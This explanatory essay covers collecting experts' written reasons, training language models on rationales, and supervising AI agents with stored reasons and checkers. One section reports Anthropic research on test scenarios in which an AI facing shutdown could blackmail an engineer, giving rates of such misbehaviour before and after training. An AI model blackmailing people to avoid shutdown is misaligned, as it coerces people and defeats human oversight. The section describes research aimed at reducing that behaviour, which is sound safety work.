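American courts have long had a problem with reasons of this kind. Trial lawyers can use *peremptory challenges* to remove some prospective jurors without explaining why. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court banned prosecutors from removing jurors this way because of their race. If the other side accuses a prosecutor of breaking this rule, the prosecutor may have to give a reason unrelated to race, and the judge then decides whether to believe it.

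In *Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications*, Sommers and Norton (2007) asked participants to play a prosecutor and remove one of two prospective jurors. One juror was familiar with police misconduct and the other was sceptical about statistics, so a prosecutor could plausibly object to either. They varied which juror was Black, and participants were more likely to remove a juror when he was Black. Yet 96% of participants gave familiarity with police misconduct or scepticism about statistics as their most important reason, according to *Negotiating peremptory challenges*.

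Many of that 96% would have removed the same juror whatever his race, so their neutral reason was probably the real one. The experiment shows that the group was biased and that almost nobody's stated reason revealed it. A judge sees only one lawyer remove one juror, and so has no comparison group. Other research on jury selection suggests that banning challenges based on race or gender may simply encourage lawyers to search for a neutral reason, which they usually find.

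Police officers in the United States also have to give reasons when they stop someone in the street on suspicion. In New York, they ticked boxes on a form, such as "furtive movements" and "high crime area". Jeffrey Fagan and Amanda Geller analysed these forms and argued in 2015 that officers had learned scripts, standard sets of reasons that they used repeatedly. An often-repeated reason may still be true, since an officer who patrols the same street may keep seeing the same behaviour, but a supervisor who has read "furtive movements" many times learns almost nothing about a particular stop from reading it again.

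Researchers have also looked for gaming without finding it. Persell and colleagues worried that doctors in the antibiotic pilot would record a cold as sinusitis, which sometimes needs an antibiotic. If many doctors had done this, diagnoses that did not justify antibiotics would have become less common. They rose slightly instead, from 26.0% of visits for respiratory illness in the year before the trial to 28.7% during it. Diagnoses of sinusitis and sore throat stayed at about 24%. The study was small and could have missed a few doctors who changed their diagnoses, but Persell and colleagues note that earlier studies had not found such changes either.

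Doctors may have had little reason to cheat in this way. A false diagnosis stays in the patient's record and could mislead the next doctor, and a doctor who still wanted to prescribe the antibiotic could type a few words or leave the box empty. The prosecutor has a much stronger reason to cheat, because admitting bias would lose the challenge, while a neutral reason is easy to give and hard to disprove. Such cheating is probably most common in situations like the prosecutor's. A bank that gave bonuses for well-written notes could therefore expect more of it than one that only asked for notes.

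### Expertise that people keep to themselves

Some workers may withhold their reasons altogether. Fast Company (2026) reported in a headline that more than a third of workers say they are hoarding expertise because they fear being replaced by the AI agents they are asked to train. The version of the article on Faisal Hoque's website does not name the survey behind this figure, so readers cannot tell who answered or what counted as hoarding. It could mean anything from refusing to train an agent to not mentioning a useful shortcut.

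Measuring how many workers hide what they know from their employer would be hard even with a good survey. Workers who do this may not admit it, and others may describe ordinary reluctance to write documentation as resistance. But workers' fear of losing their jobs is reasonable, since Meta confirmed large layoffs within days of starting to record its employees' work.

Commentators have compared such workers to the factory hands the engineer Frederick Winslow Taylor studied in the early twentieth century. In The Straits Times' *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026), Sarah O'Connor describes how Taylor sent managers with stopwatches and notebooks to record every stage of every job. Managers then told workers what to do, how to do it and how long to take. Workers hated this, and some went on strike. Fast Company adds that many had deliberately worked slowly, which Taylor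 called "systematic soldiering". They expected that managers who found out a job could be done faster would demand more work without raising pay to match.

The comparison fits the workers' motives better than their situation, because a manager could time an uncooperative factory worker, but nobody can directly observe a loan officer's doubts about a hotel contract. O'Connor argues that employers therefore need workers' consent and active help, which could give experienced staff more bargaining power than they expect. She cites the investment firm Bridgewater, where AI models correctly identified relevant news and documents only about half the time. A smaller model reached about 85% after the firm's experts helped train it.

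People also withhold knowledge for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Tetlock and Mellers warn that analysts may hoard information or even sabotage each other's work if their agency judges them individually on their results. They suggest that judging the team's results would reduce the problem. If a bank ranks its loan officers by their default rates, each has a reason not to tell the others how she spots a bad loan.

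Another motive is fear of how someone might use the record later. Suppose the officer writes that she is worried about the hotel, approves the loan anyway, and the bakery defaults. Her manager could read the note at her next appraisal as proof that she saw the danger and ignored it, and a lawyer could make the same argument if the loan led to a lawsuit. An officer who was just as worried but left that out of her note would be easier to defend, even though her note would be a less complete record of her reasoning.

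Fear of liability can make records longer as well as shorter, because a written reason can protect its author. The doctor who mentions a blood clot in case the patient sues is an example. People who expect a lawsuit have reason to list every alternative they rejected and to sound confident about rejecting it. They will be more reluctant to record a doubt they did not resolve, or an alternative they rejected because they were short of time.

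### Ways to get franker reasons, and what they cost

An employer could promise to keep the reasons confidential. The officer would have less to fear from admitting a doubt or a weak motive, but the bank would lose the benefits of having colleagues read the reasons. The antibiotic prompts worked partly because clinicians knew that colleagues could read what they typed. Colleagues would also be unable to correct mistakes in reasons they never saw. Even then, the employer could not guarantee confidentiality, because a court may order it to hand over its records.

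The bank could get some of both benefits by asking for two accounts. Before she approved the loan, the officer would write a short reason for colleagues to read. A researcher outside her chain of command would also interview her in confidence about a few of her loans. If she told the researcher about the hotel but left it out of her notes, the bank would learn what kind of doubt its notes tend to miss. This would take more of her time, and the two accounts could embarrass the bank if both ended up in court.

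An employer could make a more modest promise to keep the reasons out of appraisals. Colleagues could still read and question the reasons, but what staff wrote would not affect their pay. Staff may be hard to convince. Meta made this promise about its recordings, and then an employee found that everyone at the company could access them. Even a sincere employer may later find another use for the records, as Brown and colleagues did when they suggested measuring clinicians by their justifications. A bank's promise would be more convincing if an outside organisation held the notes and gave managers only summaries that did not identify individual officers.

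Payment could help with workers who fear for their jobs, but it might have to be large. Suppose the officer earns $70,000 a year and believes that explaining her methods raises her risk of losing her job by ten percentage points. If finding a similar job would take six months, her expected loss is a tenth of $35,000, or $3,500, which a $500 bonus would not cover. Fast Company also recommends a share of any savings, credible commitments about jobs, and continuing work for experts as reviewers of the AI system. A real commitment to keep her on would reduce the risk itself, but it would also limit how much the bank could save by using AI.

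If the bank pays the officer for each note, it will get more notes, but they may not be any franker. It could instead pay for notes that help a colleague predict her later decisions, which stock phrases would not do. But she might then start to lend by whichever rule is easiest to write down, so the bank would have to watch for changes in her decisions.

Random audits take less work than checking everything and can still discourage false statements. If an officer invents a fact in 40 notes and the bank checks one note in 20, it has an 87% chance of checking at least one of those 40 (1 − 0.95⁴⁰). But comparing notes with bank statements catches only false facts. An officer who favours her schoolmates and cites their cash flow, which really is excellent, would pass every time. To catch her, the auditor would need to compare many of her decisions or give her altered files, which takes much longer.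 Frequent audits might also make honest officers write more defensively.

The design of the form also affects the reasons people give. A menu is quick to fill in and its answers are easy to count, but it shows everyone which answers are acceptable. Free text allows reasons that the designers did not expect, but clinicians often entered a stock phrase or nothing, and the employer has to pay someone to read the answers. One solution is to start with free text, read a few hundred answers and build a menu from them, keeping a box for anything else. The menu should include the embarrassing reasons. A hospital that offered "the patient insisted" as an option would probably learn how often that happens, as long as choosing it did not count against anyone.

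## Training models on experts' reasons

Suppose the bank has several thousand of the credit officer's notes, each linked to the file she read and the decision she made, and wants to train a language model to assess loans as she does. A language model writes text one small piece at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next piece, and training raises the probability of the text it should have written. The model could learn to write a note before each decision, or read the notes for help during training. The officer could also mark the parts of each file that mattered to her, for the model to learn from.

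### Where the reason goes

Let x be the loan file, r the officer's rationale and a her decision. To train the model to write the rationale and then the decision, the bank minimises a penalty, which researchers call a *loss*:

loss = −log p(r | x) − log p(a | x, r)

Here p(r | x) is the probability the model assigns to the officer's exact note based on the file, and p(a | x, r) is the probability it assigns to her decision based on the file and the note. The negative logarithm makes the penalty zero when a probability is 1 and very large when the probability is close to 0. If the model assigns a probability of 0.02 to a short note and 0.9 to the decision, the penalties are 3.91 and 0.11 (using natural logarithms), and the loss is 4.02.

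The note usually accounts for most of the loss, because it has dozens of words and the decision has one. Unless the bank gives the decision extra weight, the model is mostly trained to imitate how the officer writes. The two terms add up to −log p(r, a | x), the combined loss for the note and the decision. A model can reduce this loss by reproducing the officer's note and decision, whether or not the reasons in the note led to the decision.

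The model can also reduce the penalty for the decision without learning to connect the flood with the approval. If a note begins "I approved this because", the model can get the decision from those words. The bank should remove such phrases before training.

Developers usually leave the case material out of the training loss. *LegalEvolver* (2026), which predicts court judgments, learns to produce reasoning, search queries and predictions, but uses the documents it retrieves only as input.

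A model can also read a rationale during training without learning to write it. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (Phan, Hegde and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach on problems whose answers a program can check. The model first tries each problem without help. If all its attempts fail, it sees the beginning of a worked solution in the next round of training, and a little more after each further failure. When a hint leads to a better answer than any of the unaided attempts, the researchers train the model to give that answer without the hint.

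Experts often write tersely, or in a style far from the model's own, so a small model trained to copy their worked solutions may memorise them without learning to solve the problems. Phan and colleagues therefore do not simply train the model to copy the solutions. Hints help most with hard problems. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts without a hint and 30% with one. Sixteen attempts without the hint have a 15% chance of producing at least one right answer, while eight without it followed by eight with it have a 95% chance. The bank would struggle to use this method, because no program can check straight away whether a loan was a good idea.

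An older method is to have people mark the evidence for their decisions. In 2007 Omar Zaidan and colleagues asked people who were labelling film reviews as positive or negative to highlight the passages that supported the label. The researchers then made copies of the reviews with highlighted passages removed and trained a program to classify the copies with less confidence than the originals, which made it more accurate. The credit officer could highlight the letter about the flood in a few seconds. But a highlight doesn't show how she used the letter or which alternatives she rejected, and she couldn't highlight her liking for the owner because it isn't in the file.

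Researchers then began to collect explanations in people's own words. In 2018, Oana-Maria Camburu and colleagues published e-SNLI, a well-known early dataset containing written explanations of whether one sentence follows from another.

### Whether the reasons help

A developer can find out what the reasons add by training the same model twice on the same cases, once with the reasons and once without. Cohen and Hope (2026) did this in *MUSE*, using 32,557 sets of problem, solution and rationale extracted from scientific papers. They trained one version of a model to give the solution directly and another to write the rationale first. OpenAI's GPT-5 then judged each version's solutions to 156 new problems.

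Cohen and Hope tried this with two models. For Qwen3-32B, the version trained on rationales gave the better solution on 63% of the problems, compared with 21% for the version trained without them. Training on rationales raised the model's average score for technical detail from 3.22 to 4.05 out of 10 and for novelty from 3.09 to 3.80. It made no significant difference for the other model, a version of DeepSeek-R1.

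Neither model was better after this training than before. The original Qwen3-32B scored 4.53 for technical detail and 4.21 for novelty, so the rationales may mainly have limited the harm from the training. Cohen and Hope call the experiment preliminary.

The rationales were also imperfect. An AI audit of a sample against the original paragraphs found that about 74% were the authors' own justification. Even these come from published papers, which usually present a tidy argument, much as Parnas and Clements advised software teams to do. The experiment therefore tests whether a model can learn from plausible written reasons, which may not be the ones that led the scientists to their solutions.

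Reasons can help a model even when another AI model invented them. In *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?*, Lu, Huang and colleagues (2025) used records of 31,865 Amazon shopping sessions, which show what people clicked but not why. They gave an AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each page and the shopper's next action, along with some transcripts of real shoppers thinking aloud, and had it write a reason for the action. They then trained smaller models to predict shoppers' next actions, with and without these invented reasons.

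| Model and training data | Next action predicted correctly | Score for predicting purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, actions only | 16.7% | 26.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, actions and invented reasons | 17.3% | 33.9% |
| Mistral-7B, actions only | 14.2% | 18.0% |
| Mistral-7B, actions and invented reasons | 15.8% | 30.1% |

The purchase score combines the share of real purchases that the model predicted with the share of its predicted purchases that were real. The reasons improved this score far more than the prediction of single clicks.

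Lu and colleagues say they did not intend the reasons to reproduce what shoppers thought. A sentence such as "I'm looking for options with high ratings" may help just by pointing the model to the part of the page related to the click. More accurate predictions therefore don't show that the reasons in the training data are true.

### How developers collect reasons, and what they do when they run short

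Some researchers have tried to collect real reasons at the moment people act. For *OPeRA*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025) recruited 84 Amazon customers to shop as usual for four weeks with a browser plug-in that recorded what they did. After certain kinds of action, the shoppers had an 8% chance of being asked, in a pop-up box, to explain what they had just done.

The 51 people who provided usable sessions produced 28,904 recorded actions and 604 reasons, about one for every 48 actions. After Wang and colleagues removed scrolling and other less meaningful actions, 207 reasons remained. Asking for reasons during the session limits forgetting and hindsight, but a shopper who has just had to justify one click may choose the next more carefully, as Ericsson and Simon would expect.

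Professionals' time costs more than shoppers', and the work can be tedious. In *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*, Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) report on 12 weeks that one of them spent with a university team building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The team wanted example conversations from the university's teaching consultants. The consultants grew tired of repetitive tasks, and some worried that their knowledge would end up in training data. They participated partly because they trusted the university and wanted to shape a tool for their own community. The team could not get enough material from them, so it used synthetic data for the rest.

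Developers also use synthetic reasons in fields where experts write a great deal. For *LegalOne* (2026), a family of models for legal work, the developers had another model write step-by-step reasoning based on legal papers, commentaries and textbooks, because they found that the logic in judgments and scholarly writing is often implicit or scattered.

Li, Shi and Ward (2024), in *Latent Feature Mining for Predictive Model Enhancement with Large Language Models*, stretched a very small number of reasons much further. They worked with data from an American programme that supervises and supports people who would otherwise go to prison. Case managers there draw on experience to judge things the database doesn't record, such as how much support someone has at home. To teach a model to judge how likely a person was to reoffend, the researchers took four steps:

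1. They had a language model turn each person's data into a short written profile.
2. They wrote 40 rationales connecting a profile to a risk level, using expert input and the programme's rules for calculating risk scores.
3. They gave a language model another person's data, that person's true risk score and one of the 40 rationales as an example, and had it write a similar rationale. Repeating this produced 3,000 synthetic rationales.
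4. They trained GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, two older language models, on the 3,000 rationales and tested them on people who were not in the training data.

The better of the two was about 75% accurate, compared with 45% to 60% for conventional statistical models, according to Chicago Booth's *The Best Experts May Be People-Assisted Machines*. Accuracy improved most for people at very high risk, whom the conventional models mostly put in the next lower risk group.

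This is a good result from 40 rationales, but it doesn't show that the model reasons like a case manager. The model that wrote the synthetic rationales already had each person's score, so it wrote justifications for a known answer. The researchers also based the 40 originals partly on the rules for calculating that score, so the trained models may have learned those rules more than anyone's judgement. The comparison was with much simpler models, so it doesn't separate the benefit of the rationales from the benefit of using a language model.

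Generating many synthetic rationales from a few originals can also reproduce the originals' mistakes. The reasoning in one illustration by Li and colleagues treats being single as a sign that a person lacks support. If one of the 40 originals made a similarly doubtful assumption, and the researchers used each original equally often, about 75 of the 3,000 synthetic rationales could repeat it.

### Working backwards from the decision

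A rival approach uses no human reasons. In *LeAct*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) start with only a situation and the expert's action. They tell a model what the expert did and have it write eight possible explanations. They then test whether each explanation makes the model more likely to choose the expert's action, keep up to two that do, and train the model to write that reasoning followed by the action. They repeat the process for three rounds.

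The test compares two probabilities. If z is a candidate explanation, its score is

Δ = log p(a | x, z) − log p(a | x)

The first term uses the probability the model gives to the expert's action after reading the explanation. The second uses the probability without the explanation, which Yang and colleagues estimate by averaging four of the model's own attempts. A positive Δ means the explanation helped.

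Suppose the bank tries this on the bakery's loan, which the officer approved. Without help, the model gives approval a probability of 0.50. Here are four of the model's candidate explanations.

| Candidate explanation | Probability of approval after reading it | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| A flood caused the missed payments and is now over | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| The owner has been a customer for 12 years | 0.90 | 0.59 |
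| People always need bread | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| The credit score is below the cut-off | 0.20 | −0.92 |

For example, the first Δ is log 0.90 − log 0.50 = 0.59. The bank would discard the last two explanations and train the model on the other two. But if the officer acted on the flood and gave no weight to the 12 years, one of the two explanations the bank kept is wrong about her reasons, even though it scores as high as the other.

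Scoring explanations for the other four past loans would not help the bank choose between the event rule and the customer rule, since both fit those loans too. A high Δ shows that an explanation helps predict a decision, but an explanation can do that without being the expert's own.

This problem hardly arises in Yang and colleagues' experiments, because most of their experts were programs that calculate good strategies for poker and similar games. Such a program has no reasons in words, so an explanation only has to be useful. In a simplified form of Texas hold'em, a model trained with LeAct beat one trained only on the program's actions by an average of 0.06 big blinds a hand, or 60 cents if the big blind (a compulsory bet) is $10.

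In a smaller poker game, choosing explanations by Δ also worked better than choosing them at random. The researchers then used a simpler version of the score in a simulated task where a robot stacks cubes. On tasks it had not trained on, the LeAct model placed 58% of the cubes correctly, compared with 40% for a model that had only copied actions.

With a human expert, the method would produce post-hoc rationalizations for her decisions. The bank might still get a model that predicts those decisions well, but it should not store the explanations as her rationale records. The bank could also use Δ to check the notes she wrote herself. If they rarely made her decisions easier to predict, either the model did not understand them or they had little to do with how she decides, and it would be worth interviewing her about a few of them.

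### What false reasons teach a model

If the officer decides by how long she has known a customer but writes about floods and illnesses, a model trained on her notes for the five past loans will probably approve loan 6, which she would reject. Adding hundreds of loans to the training data would improve the model's predictions but not its explanations. The added loans would include applications from new customers that she had rejected despite a fire or a flood, writing some other reason, such as too little collateral. The model could learn to produce that reason whenever an applicant was new. It would then predict her decisions accurately but explain them as misleadingly as she does, and its accuracy might persuade a supervisor to trust its explanations.

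Stock phrases cause a different problem. If the officer writes "acceptable risk" on every loan she approves, the phrase only reveals the decision, just as "I approved this because" does. If she writes it on every loan, approved or not, the model learns to ignore the phrase when deciding. The model will still learn to write the phrase, because the loss has a separate term for the note, so its rationales will be unrelated to its decisions.

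Developers therefore try to remove bad rationales before training. *PINSIEVE* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest, the image-sharing site, does this for a model that looks for low-quality posts. Human reviewers label each post, and a "teacher" model writes a rationale that must agree with the label. Another AI system then compares the rationale with the image and the label, and either judges it faithful or identifies a fault such as *confabulation*, *forced rationalization* or *over-interpretation*. Depending on the verdict, Pinterest keeps the rationale, sends it back for rewriting or drops it.

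In a sample, 92.2% of the rationales were judged faithful. Of the rest, 44.4% seemed to result from mistakes in the human labels, and another 38.8% were errors by the teacher that it could correct with feedback. A strained rationale can therefore be a sign that the label is wrong.

The rationales Pinterest calls "faithful" are closer to "sound", because the checking system can test only whether the evidence supports them. The data doesn't include the human reviewer's reasons, so nobody can compare the rationales with them.

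Training on the rationales helped. At similar error rates, a model trained with them could let 46.9% of posts skip human review, compared with 42.9% for a model trained without them. In use, the model gives only a score, without a rationale. Gao and colleagues do not report whether removing the bad rationales made the model more accurate.

*EgoLAP* (Zha, Grover and colleagues, 2026) trains robots in a similar way, adding written reasons to recordings of people and robots handling objects, such as why a pair of hands pulls dough backwards in a bowl. Learning to predict these reasons made the robots considerably better at their tasks, even though they don't write out reasons while they work. Developers who care only about performance can therefore use reasons in training without showing them to users.

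If a bank cleans its officers' notes by keeping the ones a reviewer finds convincing, it will keep good post-hoc rationalizations and throw out awkward but honest reasons, like the doctor's note that the patient insisted on a test. It would do better to start by checking for faults it can prove, such as a fact that the file contradicts, text copied from an earlier note, or a note written after the loan went wrong. It could then run prediction and removal tests on a sample of each officer's loans and give less weight to the notes of officers who did badly.

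### How AI-written reasoning differs from the real thing

The bank could also have a model rewrite short notes as full explanations, but the explanations may no longer resemble anyone's thinking. Borchers, Vie and Azevedo (2026), in *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud*, compared AI-written text with 630 remarks that ten students made while thinking aloud about chemistry problems. They asked GPT-4.1 to play a beginner and produce the student's next remark.

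The AI's remarks were much longer and more orderly than the students'. One student said only "Two atoms", while GPT-4.1 began "Alright, let me try to lay this out step by step" and worked through most of the problem. The AI's remarks were scored for similarity in meaning to the students' remarks, with 1 being identical. They averaged 0.16 when the AI saw only the student's previous remark and 0.19 when it also saw the problem and the student's earlier work.

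GPT-4.1 also greatly overestimated how well the students would do. They got about 36% of the steps right, but it put their average chance of success at 69%, or 83% when it had the extra information about the student. That information made its remarks slightly more similar in meaning, but also increased the overestimate.

The low similarity scores are hard to interpret without knowing how well another student would have guessed the next remark. Borchers and colleagues also used very simple instructions and an older model, and experts think aloud more coherently than beginners. But the differences in length and confidence are large, and they affect parts of a rationale that people already tend to omit, such as how certain they were. If a model fills in those parts with confident prose, a second model trained on the result will learn few of the experts' doubts.

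### Teaching a model why to behave well

Developers who want to teach a model values need sound reasons more than a record of anyone's actual reasons. The fullest recent test comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) wanted to stop Claude from misbehaving in invented scenarios where it could achieve its goal by doing something harmful. In one, an AI learns that the engineer about to shut it down is having an affair, and it can blackmail him.

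The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of AI-written examples and measured how often it took the tempting option in three such scenarios.

| Training examples | How often the model misbehaved |
|---|---|
| None of these | 22% |
| An AI resists similar temptations | 15% |
| An AI resists similar temptations and discusses the ethics | About 3% |
| An AI advises a person who faces an ethical dilemma | About 1% |

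The examples in the second row all showed the right behaviour in situations very like the test, but they made only a modest difference. Adding the reasons made a much larger difference. The advice in the last row was less like the test, since the person faced the dilemma and the AI only discussed it, but it worked at least as well with about a tenth as much text as the second row. The model trained on advice also behaved best overall in a broader automated assessment, which suggests it had learned more than how to pass these three tests.

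The quality of the explanations mattered a lot. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit the *constitution*, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should think and behave. When the researchers skipped this step, the trained model misbehaved 19% of the time.

They also tried teaching the reasons without any conversations, by training a model on documents about the constitution and on stories in which an AI behaves well and the narrator describes its thinking. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of such documents lasted through later training in which the model learned from rewards.

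These results are an encouraging sign that models can learn from reasons, but they come from one company's tests of its own models in a small number of fictional situations. An AI wrote all the reasons, so the results don't show whether experts' notes would work as well. Kutasov and colleagues also point out that they use "reasoning" to mean the explanation the model gives to a user. They switched off the separate working that Claude can do before it answers, so the study doesn't show whether the model acts well because of the reasons it has learned to give.

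It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from the reasons themselves. The researchers got examples with more ethical discussion by telling the AI that wrote them to be open, oppose deception and leave final decisions to people. The trained model may have picked up those commitments from the tone of the examples as much as from the arguments. A developer could test this by keeping the action in each example and swapping the explanations between examples, so that the explanations were just as earnest but about the wrong case. If a model trained on the swapped examples behaved equally well, the arguments would have added little.

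## Supervising AI agents with recorded reasons

A bank can also use its officers' reasons without training a model on them. It can store the rationale records, let an agent look up the ones that resemble a new application, and check the agent's reasons against them. Agents still need this kind of supervision. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real work tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

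### One loan through the cycle

Suppose the applicant for loan 6 owns a launderette. She missed several payments after a fire, has since reopened, and has been a customer for a year. The bank already has rationale records for the first five loans, and handles the new one like this:

1. An agent reads the application and searches the store for similar ones.
2. It proposes a decision, with a reason that cites the records it relied on.
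3. A checker, usually another AI model, compares the reason with the application and the records.
4. If the checker finds a problem, the case goes to a credit officer.
5. The officer accepts or overrides the proposal and writes down why, and the bank adds that record to the store.

The agent could make opposite proposals from the same five loans, depending on what "similar" means in the first step. If it searches by years as a customer, the closest matches are loans 2 and 4, which the officer rejected. If it searches her recorded reasons for mentions of businesses interrupted by a single event, it finds the loans involving the flood, the illness and the roadworks, all of which she approved. Recorded reasons are therefore useful even before anyone checks the agent's proposal, because they show which facts to search by.

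Suppose the agent finds the three approvals and proposes to lend because "a fire caused the missed payments and the business has reopened, as with the bakery's flood". The checker confirms that the bakery's record exists and that the fire is in the launderette's file. But the officer had approved the bakery partly because its sales had recovered, and the agent hasn't mentioned the launderette's sales, so the checker passes the case to her. She finds that sales are only half their old level, rejects the application and writes: "Fire is over but customers haven't come back. Would approve at 80% of old sales." The next time a reopened business applies, the agent will find this reason, which is more precise than any in the first five records.

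Researchers in *case-based reasoning* built programs like this long before language models. In 1994 Agnar Aamodt and Enric Plaza summarised the method in four steps: retrieve a similar case, reuse its solution, revise it, and retain the result. HYPO, a legal program from the 1980s, could also identify how a precedent differed from the case at hand. But someone had to code the important features of every case by hand. A language model can read the officer's note as written, so the method now takes much less work.

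### Context graphs

Jaya Gupta and Ashu Garg, investors at the venture capital firm Foundation Capital, proposed the business version of this idea in December 2025. In *Context Graphs*, they argue that companies' software stores the results of decisions but not the exceptions, precedents and approvals behind them. If a company recorded these in a decision trace each time it made a decision, and linked the traces to the customers, policies and people involved, it would have a *context graph* that agents could search.

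In one of their examples, an agent proposes a 20% discount to keep a customer, although company policy allows only 10%. The agent has found three serious service failures, a threat to cancel, and a similar exception that a vice-president approved the previous quarter. The finance department agrees to the discount, and the sales database records only "20% discount". According to *Decision traces are the missing data layer*, a summary of their essay, a trace would also show who approved the exception, under what policy and on what precedent.

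Gupta and Garg expect companies that keep such records to become the next trillion-dollar software businesses. They later pointed to Maximor, PlayerZero and Regie as companies building context graphs. Foundation Capital has invested in all three, so Gupta and Garg have a financial interest in the idea.

Forrester's *We've Been Building The Foundation For 40 Years* replies that most of the parts are old. Forrester advises the corporate technology departments that built many of them. Companies have mapped their software and its owners since the 1980s and reconstructed workflows from event logs since about 2011, and some already keep architecture decision records. Forrester agrees that a searchable layer of reasons would be new, but says the reasons are mostly scattered across many systems rather than missing.

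Forrester also doubts that agents will build up a good store of reasons just by being present when people make decisions. Keeping a record accurate is much harder than creating it, and takes people whose job is to correct it. Many important decisions also leave nothing to log, such as Forrester's example of credit overrides, which people often settle by phone or in a corridor. If the officer asked a trusted colleague about the bakery's hotel contract over coffee, her doubt would not appear in any context graph.

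Neither Foundation Capital nor Forrester gives figures comparing agents that had a context graph with agents that did not. Pinterest's results come from a working company, but Pinterest used rationales to train its model rather than having the model look them up. A bank could run the missing comparison by having the same agent assess 500 old applications with and without the store of recorded reasons, then counting how often each version matched the officers' decisions. For each application, the agent should see only records that predate it, because later ones might include the officers' decision.

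### Turning reasons into rubrics

Precedents are most useful when a past case resembles the new one. A bank can instead condense many reasons into a rubric and use it to grade every rationale the agent writes. It might derive the following rubric from the officer's notes.

| Criterion for the agent's rationale | Points |
|---|---|
| Gives the cause of the missed payments and cites a document that shows it | 5 |
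| Compares sales before and after the event, without insurance payouts | 6 |
| Names any customer who accounts for more than a quarter of sales | 3 |
| Considers a smaller loan or a guarantor | 2 |
| Treats years as a customer as enough on its own | −6 |

The score is the points earned divided by 16, the most a rationale can earn. A rationale that documents the cause and compares sales properly gets 11/16, or 69%. One that documents the cause and names the hotel, but gives the owner's 12 years as a customer as the reason for approving the loan, gets (5 + 3 − 6)/16, or 13%.

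OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) scores medical advice in this way. For its 5,000 health conversations, 262 physicians helped write 48,562 criteria for judging the replies, each worth between −10 and 10 points. A language model, GPT-4.1, checks which criteria a reply meets. In OpenAI's tests, its judgments matched physicians' judgments about as well as physicians' judgments matched each other. Scale AI's PRBench (2025) extended the approach to law and finance, with 19,356 criteria for 1,100 tasks.

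A rubric is quicker to apply than a set of precedents, but it leaves out the circumstances that produced each criterion. The officer compares sales before and after an event because the bakery and the roadside business had earlier sales to compare. Unless someone had added an exception to the rubric, an agent assessing a six-month-old café would lose six points for omitting a comparison it could not make.

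Experts also change their criteria as they grade. In *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024), Shreya Shankar and colleagues watched nine developers build automatic graders for language models. The developers needed criteria to grade outputs, but often worked out their criteria only by grading. Shankar and colleagues called this *criteria drift*. For example, the credit officer might at first ask only for the cause of the missed payments, then add "cites a document" after the agent blames a flood that never happened.

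Nine people are too few to show how common criteria drift is, but loan officers are probably prone to it too. A bank should have its officers grade a few dozen rationales before it settles on a rubric. It should also date each version of the rubric and regrade old rationales when the rubric changes. Otherwise, the agent's average could fall from 80% to 70% only because an officer had become stricter.

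### Whether a model can judge as experts do

A checker has to judge reasons roughly as the experts would, which can be difficult when no program can verify the answer. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research experienced researchers would prefer. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored 135 proposals written by a model from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence.

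The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, picked the preferred proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. With so few pairs, each model's result could be about ten points too high or too low, so Fable 5 may not be much better than the other models. Most models did about as well as guessing, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best at the time on general tests of agents. A bank therefore shouldn't assume that a capable agent will also be a good checker.

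The human figure is uncertain too. To estimate it, Baig and colleagues often had to compare one researcher's score for the first proposal with another's score for the second. Agreement was 83% where a single other researcher had scored both, but there were only 50 such pairs. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither people nor models could form a considered opinion, because people had only about ten minutes per proposal and the models could not search the web. The test also measures agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which proposals would lead to useful results.

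Other researchers have given their experts much more time. For *TasteVal* (2026), a test of how well AI systems design experiments, they paid 24 people with relevant experience to read about the subject for four to 16 hours before starting. At least two people then attempted each task, designing the experiments and interpreting the results without AI help. The best attempt at each task became the standard for comparison.

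Baig and colleagues also showed models examples of the researchers' past judgements along with the rubric, which is close to giving an agent precedents. This raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 48% to 54%, lowered Claude Opus 5's from 51% to 41%, and barely changed Fable 5's. The models' explanations suggested that they often used crude shortcuts, such as noting which techniques a particular researcher liked. A lending agent could similarly learn from the store that one officer approves many food businesses without learning why.

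Models did not always follow the rubric either. It told graders not to focus on how well a proposal answered the question that had prompted it. But in 42% of cases where two proposals answered the same question, the models' explanations relied mainly on how well each one answered it. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 points, though on only 18 pairs. If a bank does not want its checker to consider how long someone has been a customer, removing that fact from the checker's copy of the file would be safer than telling the checker to ignore it.

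### How many errors a checker catches

Suppose the bank's agent makes 1,000 lending decisions, and 20 of them are wrong. The checker flags 70% of the wrong decisions and 10% of the right ones.

| | Wrong decisions | Right decisions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14 | 98 | 112 |
| Not flagged | 6 | 882 | 888 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Only 14 of the 112 flags, or one in eight, are real errors, and six errors pass unnoticed. In general, if a share p of decisions are wrong, and the checker flags a share s of the wrong ones and f of the right ones, then

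share of flags that are real = ps / (ps + (1 − p)f)

Most flags are false because right decisions greatly outnumber wrong ones. As the agent improves, a larger share of the flags are false, which makes the human reviewer's job duller. If the agent improved until only five decisions in 1,000 were wrong, about 3% of the flags would be correct.

The checker is still useful. The 112 decisions it flagged contain 14 errors, while 112 chosen at random would contain about two on average. At ten minutes each, an officer could review the flagged decisions in just under 19 hours, compared with 167 hours for all 1,000.

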